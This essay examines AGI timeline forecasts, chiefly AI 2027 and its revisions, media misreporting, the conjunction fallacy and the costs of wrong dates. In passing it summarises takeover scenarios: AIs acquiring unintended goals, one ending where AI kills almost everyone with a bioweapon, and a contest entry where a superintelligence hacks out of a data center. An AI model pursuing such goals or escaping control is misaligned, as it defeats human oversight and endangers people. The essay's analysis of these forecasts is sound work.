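| 2025 | Developers improve answers by running models for longer, in groups that check each other's work | Close to today's reasoning models and AI agents |
| 2025 | Useful agents come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy | Useful agents came, but from training on mathematics, coding and web research |
| 2026 | The age of the AI assistant begins | Right, according to Kokotajlo and Collier |
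| 2026 | Liberals and conservatives use separate sets of online technology | Wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the predictions Kokotajlo's essay made for 2022 to 2024, counting 19 as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right, and seven as wrong. The predictions were less accurate for later years, with seven of the nine for 2022 right but only seven of the 16 for 2024. All seven wrong predictions went beyond what experts agreed on in 2021.

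The grader spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader also listed the prediction about bigger models among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss.

Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI and beyond. In an introduction to AI 2027 reposted on a forum, he admitted that he "chickened out" and published only the part up to 2026. His median date for AGI was then about 2029, so the published part ended before AGI.

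The record of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is limited evidence about AI 2027. When Thane (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, asked Kokotajlo to compare the two, he said AI 2027 felt more speculative. In 2021 he was extrapolating fairly ordinary growth in AI and its effects on society, and people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the essay seemed about right. AI 2027 does the same for its first two years, but then AI starts rapidly speeding up its own development. He said it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier essay did in 2025.

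### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that AGI by 2027 was plausible is as ambiguous as the CIA's "serious possibility", and others have since reported it as a firmer claim. For example, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says he "predicted AGI by 2027". The scorecard graded eight of his major predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, but discloses that AI probably generated more than 30% of the text, so the details need checking.

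If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that he only called it plausible. But if it does arrive by then, he should also get less credit than someone who gave it a high probability.

### What AI 2027 predicted

AI 2027 is the sequel Kokotajlo hadn't written in 2021. He and his co-authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They called their task impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but thought it worth attempting for the same reason armies rehearse wars.

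One reason to be concrete was to find questions the team would otherwise have missed. Kokotajlo gave an example in Sun's podcast episode *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025). In one of the games, players asked their superhuman AIs to build a reliable lie detector. This made a US-China treaty much easier to enforce, because each side could question the other's leaders about cheating. It also let the president test officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't thought about lie detectors until then.

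The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. These are some of its main events.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| January 2027 | A new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of progress on algorithms |
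| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of its best programmer far faster and in many copies |
| Mid-2027 | AI passes the human level |
| By early 2028 | Superintelligence arrives |
| About 2029 | AI has automated most of the economy |
| 2030 | In one of two endings, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

### Where AI 2027's authors put their doubts

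The authors described the story in the foreword as one of many possible futures. They stated their doubts more precisely in places that fewer people would read.

Alexander gave the clearest statement of uncertainty in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, where he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about an 80% chance that events will move more slowly than the story. Lifland later used the same figure for his own view. Someone who read only the scenario's website wouldn't have seen Alexander's description.

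In a box that readers had to open, AI 2027 said that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. It also said that AI's rise during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, was "roughly our median guess", though it might happen up to about five times slower or faster. This meant that the rise would take about a year once it began, with a range from ten weeks to five years, but a reader could easily have thought that 2027 was the median date for it.

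The two endings of AI 2027 don't reflect doubt about the date either. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and humanity dies, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives. Lifland told AXRP that the team worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But the endings split only after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, so superhuman AI arrives at about the same time in both.

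AI 2027 put most of its numbers in research supplements. These included two models of when the superhuman coder would arrive, with medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project that his own median was 2030 because the models might be flawed or incomplete.

One of the models left out an important source of uncertainty. It extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, which at first doubled every 4.5 months. In one version, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings together is

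4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

If each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete took 10% less time than the one before, AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks by late 2028, however short the tasks it could complete at the start. If each doubling took only 5% less time, this would take 90 months, until mid-2032. The original code varied the first doubling time between simulations but always used exactly 10% for the reduction. Nobody knew that 10% was right, so the range of dates the code produced was too narrow. Lifland later changed this.

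Other numbers in the supplements were guesses. One estimate was that a superhuman AI researcher would follow the superhuman coder after about 0.3 years. It started from a guessed 15% chance that no further work would be needed, and a guess that the work would otherwise take people about four years without AI's help. A calculation of how much AI would speed up the work then reduced that time. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025), a programmer, complained that the percentages and years came from intuition, while 193 pages of research made them look much firmer.

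Lifland agreed that the forecast relied on guesswork and that the supplement should have had a stronger disclaimer. He still thought the guesses deserved some weight, because few people had spent as long on the question. Lunt replied that more disclaimers wouldn't help, because the academic presentation contradicts them and most people don't read that far.

### The dispute over the title

Work on the first draft of AI 2027 began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument Lifland had helped develop about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. Lifland's median for AGI at publication was 2031.

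AI 2027 kept its date partly because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and partly, as Alexander admitted, because it "would be annoying to change". Moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and Kokotajlo thought it wouldn't have changed the implications much. The project was also meant to represent Kokotajlo's view more than an average of the authors' views.

A better argument for using the modal year is that a story set later needs a specific delay to fill the extra time. Suppose a builder thinks a house will take four months if nothing goes wrong, but gives a median of six because something usually does. To describe six months of work week by week, the builder would have to invent a particular delay, such as a late delivery of bricks, though no single delay is likely. AI 2027 would have needed an invented delay too if its story had been set at a later median.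 One of its authors has argued that using the modal year is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are open about it.

Critics care more about what readers will take from the title. One suggested setting the story between 2028 and 2030, which would have kept it relevant for longer. Lunt argued that the authors were still predicting doomsday around 2027, even though they stated their uncertainty. He compared them to someone who says he is very uncertain about when he will die but names the day and the second.

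Lunt was wrong about the medians, which were later than 2027. But he had read part of the research and still came away with the wrong impression, which supports his point about presentation. When Kokotajlo told him that a footnote gave the real medians, Lunt replied that the footnote was small and easy to miss, though he didn't think the authors had misrepresented anything.

The authors gradually made the explanation more prominent. They first attached the footnote to a sentence in the foreword, then moved it to the title in response to complaints like Lunt's. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a paragraph to the foreword saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. By then, much of the audience had presumably already read the scenario, or at least its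 title.

Lifland has conceded much of the criticism. He told Lunt that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start or taken the time to set the story later. He hoped to set future scenarios further out.

AI 2027 was not dishonest, since it disclosed its authors' medians from the beginning. But they knew before publication that the lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved his median for AGI to 2028, and they kept the title anyway. They could easily have stated his median in a sentence under the title.

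### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and describes what its authors think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. The year in its title therefore means something different from the year in *AI 2027*, which aimed for predictive accuracy and was explicitly not a recommendation. Alexander called *AI 2040* a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

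*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the US and China make a deal, which each can verify, to delay superintelligence until 2040. They spend the extra decade making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Life still changes enormously, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

In the scenario, 2040 is a target for governments, and superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. That is only about two years later than in AI 2027, but someone who compares only the titles could conclude that the forecasters had postponed their forecast by 13 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly reported the scenario as a proposal for a delay.

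The 2040 date is a recommendation that superintelligence arrive no sooner, so its absence by then wouldn't be a failed prediction. The 2030 date is easier to test, but only if governments don't intervene, and it isn't necessarily anyone's median forecast.

### Why detail makes a story less likely but more convincing

A scenario can't be more likely than any one of its parts. The chance that AI passes the human level in 2027 and China steals an American model can't exceed the chance of the first event alone, because the first event happens in every future where both do. People often judge the combination more likely, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

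In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The description that mentioned feminism fitted her better, so it seemed more probable.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to AI forecasting, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension of relations would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, although its question described only one way a suspension could happen. The invasion provided a cause, which made the suspension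 easier to imagine.

AI 2027 gives a cause for almost every event, so each step seems to follow naturally from the last. China steals Agent-2 because it has fallen behind, the theft intensifies the race, and the race gives OpenBrain a reason to ignore warning signs. Lifland acknowledged the appeal of this, saying that a scenario feels more pressing or real to readers than an abstract argument does.

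He also explained how the team chose the details. For the most important questions, such as whether AIs would end up with goals their makers hadn't intended, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in specifics that they knew were improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as resources, for their own sake, a guess to which the team gave only a 10–20% chance.

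Small probabilities like these shrink quickly when they are combined. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI develops at least as fast as in the story, and a 15% chance that it has those goals. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 3%. In the story, JD Vance also wins the 2028 presidential election, and if the chance of that is 25%, the chance of all three is less than 1%. The details aren't independent, since a faster race might make some of the later events more likely, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario was "extremely small".

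Even so, a detailed story can be a good reason to change one's mind. Kokotajlo told Collier that people sometimes dismiss a possibility as crazy, then write it out and find that every step makes sense. Other times they find plot holes they can't fix. Someone who thought AI takeover had almost no chance of happening because they couldn't imagine how it would happen should raise their estimate after reading a story that shows how it could.

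Deciding how far to raise it is hard, because the Poland experiment suggests that a story can seem likely just because its steps make sense. One remedy is to compare several stories. Kokotajlo has run exercises in which people spent three hours writing their own scenarios, then taped them to a wall in order of how fast AI developed. Anyone reading them would have seen plausible stories with very different dates.

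### What critics predicted in return

AI 2027's prize contest was meant to get critics to write such stories, but it drew only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor. In one, life carried on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data center. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global government.

Kokotajlo particularly wanted optimists at AI companies to describe how things would go well. In 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published an essay with predictions for that year and the next two. It disappointed Kokotajlo because it had little detail about how anyone would make AI safe or who would control it.

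Lunt's response was more useful. He had been imagining himself at Christmas 2027, gloating over his eggnog about how right he was, when he realized that it wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. Among other things, he predicted that by the end of 2027:

- AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself.
- AI would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers.
- People would broadly acknowledge that large language models were plateauing.
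- AI would make him less than 25% more productive as a programmer.
- The market for AI companions would have at least doubled.

Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, agreed that most of the full list of predictions by Lunt, a critic of the scenario, described the median case. He therefore expected the end of 2027 to look more like Lunt's predictions than like his own scenario. He thought people probably wouldn't agree that language models were plateauing, and he suspected that AI could already tell original and funny jokes, which Lunt said it still wouldn't manage.

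Kokotajlo then asked Lunt by what year he thought a superhuman coder was 50% likely to exist. Lunt said 2050, but called the estimate so uncertain that it was essentially worthless. He was more confident that one wouldn't arrive before about 2037, whereas Kokotajlo thought one would probably arrive by about 2030. They had started by arguing about whether 2027 was absurd and ended with a disagreement that events could settle.

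Lunt's own predictions have some of the faults described earlier. He gave few numbers and no probabilities, and several claims depend on words like "meaningfully". His claim about self-improvement is already in doubt because of METR's November 2026 report, which attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Lunt could answer that people still direct the research, and he never said how much acceleration would count.

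## What being wrong in public costs, and who pays

If Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027 fail, few people will notice. But AI 2027 drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, and critics were calling it a failure more than a year before 2027 began. Well-known AI researchers had made dated public predictions that failed long before that, so there is some history of how being wrong affects forecasters.

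### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, claimed in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they couldn't. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. After the chess deadline passed, Simon still shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978.

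In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him.

Governments cut funding for AI research in the mid-1970s, and people often blame dated forecasts, though the evidence is mixed. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council in 1973 and concluded that it had fallen far short of its promises. He mentioned letters from scientists who thought machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, so dated forecasts were at least part of what he reacted to. Support for AI then shrank at most British universities.

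The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed cuts in US AI funding on colleagues who had promised too much to DARPA, the military's research agency. But in 1969 Congress had also told the military to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, which would have reduced AI funding whatever anyone had forecast. Promises to funders probably did more damage than Simon's book or Minsky's interview, because funders could compare those promises with the results they had paid for. The cuts would also have affected researchers who had made no such promises.

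Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and remains one of the most prominent people warning about AI.

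If Hinton's remark harmed anyone, it was probably patients. In a survey of 484 British medical students that Sit and colleagues published in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. That figure doesn't show how many of the students had heard of Hinton, and plenty of other people were saying similar things. But if a hospital is short of radiologists because students believed a forecast, it can't recover its losses from the forecaster.

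### What Kokotajlo said in November 2025, and who responded

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". According to the AI Futures Project, he added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still, and that he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

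Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the postponement as breaking news. He wrote that the US had built its national policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it, and was rebuilding its economy around a myth. He said AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". He also claimed Kokotajlo as an ally who now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was just about true, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, but he still put the chance close to half and so would not agree with much else in Marcus's post.

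No forecast had failed yet, because 2027 was still more than a year away. A forecaster had only changed his mind. If that made the postponement "official", then the same forecasters' return to 2027 in November 2026 would make AGI official again, and Marcus would be right to reject that. He doesn't appear to have written a matching post when their dates moved earlier. He has, however, made a confident dated forecast of his own, tied to the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

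Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House, also noticed Kokotajlo's post and, by Marcus's account, was furious at having believed the original. But months earlier, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Krishnan had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong".

By then, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, had also declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. In those narratives, he wrote, there would be a rapid takeoff in which the leading model improved itself and left the others far behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialized. He added that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change", as Axios' *David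 Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes.

Sacks had a point about AI companies being clustered together, since AI 2027 had overestimated the leading American company's head start over its rivals. But the scenario places its takeoff in 2027, so the absence of one in August 2025 couldn't count against it. Because the scenario gives dates, readers can tell which part of his criticism is valid.

The White House was sceptical before Kokotajlo's post, so it's hard to blame him for that. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blamed OpenAI for giving a long-awaited name to a model that wasn't a big step up. Transformer expected policymakers to conclude that AI progress was slowing and to feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. After Kokotajlo's post, people who already doubted that AGI was near could cite a famous believer in support.

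### The January 2026 headlines

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, which the Guardian covered under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article, which the Irish Examiner also ran under a nearly identical headline, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It added that the new forecast did not estimate when AI might destroy humanity.

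Other outlets were less restrained. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" as rethinking the date of humanity's end. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027.

The AI Futures Project published a list of mistakes it found, sorted by outlet. The table also includes the date Inc gave for the end of the world.

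| What outlets reported or implied | Which outlets | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world would end in April 2027 | Inc | In the scenario AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of two endings |
| The authors had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror | They had said that they were very uncertain |
| The forecast had moved from 2027 to the 2030s | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror | This compares an old modal year with new medians or model results |
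| The dates on the model's website were Kokotajlo's | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror | The site used Lifland's settings by default |

Together these mistakes made the change look much bigger than it was. Inc's readers would have thought the forecast for superintelligence had slipped by seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by only about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

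Some of the complaints are a little harsh on the Guardian. Its story did report that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo's post. But people who read only the headline don't see a caveat in the seventh paragraph, and other outlets that retold the story didn't always keep it. Dnes.bg's Bulgarian version, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("AI's destruction of humanity is postponed"), included both the "most likely" guess and the longer timelines. HotNews.ro's Romanian version, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, said only that the scenario was one possibility among others. It also stated as fact that Vice President JD Vance had referred to AI 2027, while the Guardian had written that he "appeared to reference" it.

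The authors had made some of these errors easy. They admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new modal year very prominently. A note in a corner of the web page did identify whose settings were in use, but the authors changed the default to Kokotajlo's only after the articles came out.

This misreporting is the best-documented harm from publishing AI 2027's date, and it followed a revision rather than a failed prediction. Kokotajlo would have avoided the January coverage if he had kept his change of mind private, which is a bad incentive if we want forecasters to learn in public. The misreporting also hurt readers. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved his date for the automated coder more than a year earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", so anyone still relying on the January headlines was wrong about the direction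 of the change.

The forecasters themselves seem to have come through it well. In July 2026, Axios got the first look at their next scenario and covered it as a serious proposal. MIT Technology Review interviewed Hinton, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Toner and Kokotajlo, among others, for an article in its series on correcting AI hype. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the writer's introduction to that article in Obsolete, calls this "a weird time to be an AI doomer" but describes them as still worried. Their main reply to the backlash was that the danger hadn't gone away. But none of them depends on the public's goodwill for a living, and a junior researcher or a legislator's aide might have found the same months much harder.

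### Costs to people who didn't make the forecast

The January headlines were about Kokotajlo, but the critics in his camp fear that a missed date will discredit everyone who warns about AI.

The fear that early warnings could discredit later ones predates AI 2027. In 2023, when AI scientists' warnings had suddenly reached world leaders, some people who shared the concern thought this success might have come too soon. They imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought real benefits and some harms but no catastrophe, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue felt silly. If dangerous AI were only then starting to arrive, leaders would be harder to convince than if nobody had warned them. They advised telling people plainly that nobody knows when such AI will come, that it could easily take more than a decade, and that the work has to start now anyway.

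Others replied that AI would be so impressive by the early 2030s that nobody would laugh at the people who had worried about it. A counterargument was that impressive products might make things worse, because people who use helpful, harmless AI every day may find it harder to believe that AI could be dangerous. So far each side has some evidence. Sacks's post in August 2025 closely matched what the pessimists had predicted, and it came three years early. But in 2026 AI agents attacked real organizations and OpenAI paused some of its training, which made it harder to argue that the worry had been a fad.

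Some people feared that AI 2027's choice of year would lead the public to dismiss its authors once 2027 had passed. This may happen, but it can't have happened yet. The people who expect it haven't named a researcher who lost funding or a bill that failed because Kokotajlo changed his dates.

Leaving out the date might not help much either, since people who never gave one have still been accused of false alarms. In late 2024, before AI 2027 was published, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. A writer who shared the advocates' concerns then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and got none that qualified. This was a limited search, because the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. But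 the accusations the writer had collected didn't cite any such predictions either. Several accusers had treated a proposal to regulate AI above a certain size as a prediction that AI of that size would be catastrophic.

Because AI 2027 has a date in its title, journalists will be able to accuse it of being wrong on 1 January 2028 without doing any research. One defence of the title is that if AI has obviously become extraordinary by then, nobody will hold the year against the scenario's authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected them from criticism. The first claim seems right, but only for superhuman AI or something close to it. The second is too hasty, because two more years is a long time in this field.

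### Exhausted supporters

Predicted dates can also exhaust the people who believe them. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, compares talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. It argues that alarm is useful in an emergency such as a house fire, but that when the danger builds over decades, alarm leaves people tired and frightened without making them any safer. It attributes burnout, and a good deal of deceit and ends-justify-the-means thinking, to about two decades of trying to scare people into action.

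The post proposes that people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. This is an emotional version of a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level.

A predicted date can keep moving back even when the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Suppose someone thinks that each year, if AGI hasn't arrived yet, there is a 13% chance that it will. The chance that it arrives within five years is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%, so this person's median date is always five years away and moves back a year every year, even though their view hasn't changed. The view does become less believable as years pass without AGI, because it gives a 25% chance of ten such years and only a 6% chance of twenty. Supporters would be right to lose patience eventually, but two or three years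 is far too soon.

The first commenter on the post objected to the year. They said AI 2027 was a particularly aggressive scenario, and that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Those people didn't expect anything terrible by 2028, so the commenter argued that an uneventful 2028 shouldn't change their strategy. The commenter suggested watching for when companies can no longer scale up AI just by spending more, and have to wait for the world to make more chips.

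The evidence that dates exhaust people is mostly personal testimony. The post draws on its author's experience, including of behaving badly, but can't separate the effect of near dates from the effect of believing that AI may kill everyone. A campaigner for pausing AI development has described a more specific harm, in which some people give up projects that would have done the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which tend to be worse. These people treat their median forecast as a deadline, even though a median of 2029 implies a 50% chance that the work will still matter after that. They are misusing the forecast, but a single prominent year encourages this mistake.

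The stop-loss proposal also depends on someone having published a date, because vague dread gives no point at which to stop. Its author chose January 2028 because AI 2027 had spelled out a timeline, and by then people would have "a reasonably good sense" of what it got right. The author had trouble defining "basically like it does today", and foresaw that if the scenario failed, its defenders might say the warning had prevented it. The author suggests agreeing beforehand on what each explanation would predict.

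### Would modest predictions do the same job?

A forecaster could avoid most of these harms by predicting only the next year's benchmark scores and revenue, because missing a benchmark score by ten points doesn't lead to the headlines about the end of humanity that naming a year for superintelligence can.

In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* without the part about AGI. Its mistakes did him very little harm, and the essay greatly improved his reputation. Astral Codex Ten describes OpenAI hiring him about a year later and implies that people there had noticed how well the essay was holding up.

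Modest predictions mostly don't test a forecaster's bolder beliefs, such as when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest's survey, people who disagreed about that date scored about equally well, so readers couldn't use the scores to decide whose date to trust.

Near-term results are also more informative when they can be compared with a longer forecast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast reality is moving relative to AI 2027 helps predict when AGI might come only because the scenario goes on to describe AGI. The same is true of METR's report on Anthropic. Before it came out, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, and afterwards Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely in 2027. If Kokotajlo had kept his first forecast to himself, readers couldn't have seen how much the evidence changed his view.

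The objection is stronger against the way AI 2027 presented its date. AI 2027 could have presented the same scenario and probabilities under a title without a year. It would have received somewhat less attention, but critics could have checked everything they can check now.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Predicting too late a date can also do damage. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 50% likely by about 2050. She based her estimate on comparisons between the computation needed to train such an AI and the computation done by human brains and by evolution. Yudkowsky has attacked Open Philanthropy's past timelines as much too long. A large funder that expects to have thirty years may spend its money on projects that take that long.

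People disagree about why the estimated date was so late. One view in the discussion at Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* is that the method was sound but one input, the rate at which algorithms improve, was badly off. A critic replied that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes, none of which simply raised that rate. On this view, the same model could reasonably have given an earlier date in 2020, and may not have because 2050 was a more respectable answer. The critic admitted having no proof of this social motive.

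If the critic is right, forecasters in 2020 were protecting their reputations by giving dates that were too late. Lifland's history fits this. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, close to the numbers Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had given, and he was discounting shorter timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them. If AGI does arrive around 2028, that median was more than thirty years too late. Newspapers in several countries covered a change of two and a half years in Kokotajlo's median, but nobody wrote a headline about Lifland's. However, hardly anyone outside forecasting had heard of Lifland in 2021, and he hadn't published a scenario with 2060 in its title.

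No one has yet proved the slow forecasts wrong. In the argument over Yudkowsky's post, one defender of Cotra wrote that it would be very unfair to call people fools for expecting AGI in 2050 if it arrived after 2037. The defender also said Cotra deserved credit for pushing against people whose dates were too early.

Forecasts that put AGI too late get less blame than those that put it too early, because everyone can see the miss when a predicted date passes without AGI. The harm from a forecast that is too late is research that nobody started and laws that nobody drafted, and it's hard to be angry about those until they're needed. Such harm is also hard to document, and the case that Open Philanthropy's timelines did real damage is about as speculative as the case that AI 2027's did.

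### Who would fill the silence

Marcus thinks AI 2027 was "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because those companies raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close, and agreement from an independent group makes that claim more credible. He could be right, but he gives no example of an investor who was persuaded, and its authors' latest message seems unlikely to attract investors. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and called for an industry-wide pause.

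If independent forecasters had kept quiet, people would still have heard dates for AGI, mostly from AI companies. Companies tend to hedge their forecasts. Sam Altman called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal", and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." Employees who know more aren't always free to say so. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo was limited in how much he could speculate in public while he worked at OpenAI, and he published the promised sequel to his 2021 essay only after leaving.

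Independent forecasts aren't always the most alarming. People who build timeline models have pointed out that the models sometimes produce later dates than AI company staff mention at parties.

### What Vance took from it

Attention is the clearest gain. Few papers about AI risk reach a vice president, but Axios reports that Vance read AI 2027, and he seemed to refer to it in an interview in May 2025.

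When the interview turned to pausing AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and then "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique of the scenario, quotes the interview and concludes that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it "failed completely".

That is probably too strong, since an official who says he doesn't know hasn't ruled anything out. But AI 2027 gives a reader like Vance reasons to race. In the story, China steals the leading American model, and a reader can finish it more afraid of losing to China than of the AI. Its authors wanted him to see that the race itself leads to disaster in one of their endings. The year in the title may have helped get his attention, but it didn't determine which of the two dangers he would take more seriously.

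## How forecasters have revised their dates

Kokotajlo pushed back his date for AGI before AI 2027 was published. In February 2025 he wrote that his median "is now in 2028 btw, up from the 2027 it's been at since 2022". He credited Lifland's argument about benchmarks, but added that he probably found it convincing because of recent events, such as disappointing gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The AI Futures Project later quoted the message in a history of its forecasts. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

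Kokotajlo's revision is roughly what an honest one looks like, because he gave the old and new dates side by side, kept the milestone the same and named the evidence. Readers who see only a new date can't tell how far the forecast has moved. If the milestone has changed too, the date can move even though the forecaster's view hasn't. And if the forecaster names no evidence, readers can't tell whether the change was a response to events or to the opinions of friends.

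### Why forecasters can't expect to move in a known direction

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a company is about to publish an important test result. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the AI has done well, in which case she would raise her probability to 60%. If the AI has done badly, she has to lower it to 20%, because

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

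The same holds for any event A and any piece of evidence E:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects her probability to average 40% after a test, she already has a reason to say 40%.

A forecaster can still know which way her forecast will probably move. In the example, there is a 75% chance that it will drop by 10 points, balanced by a 25% chance that it will rise by 30. A forecaster who keeps making small moves towards later dates may be coherent, as long as she also gave some probability to a big move towards earlier ones.

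The same evidence can lead two coherent forecasters to revise their dates in opposite directions. In March 2025 METR published its first graph of time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months over six years and about every four months more recently. Kokotajlo, who had recently expected AGI by 2027, has said he felt slightly relieved by the graph. One of the AI 2027 forecasters suggested that someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 should lower that estimate a bit, someone at 20–25% should stay about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise it.

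### Why a median recedes without any error

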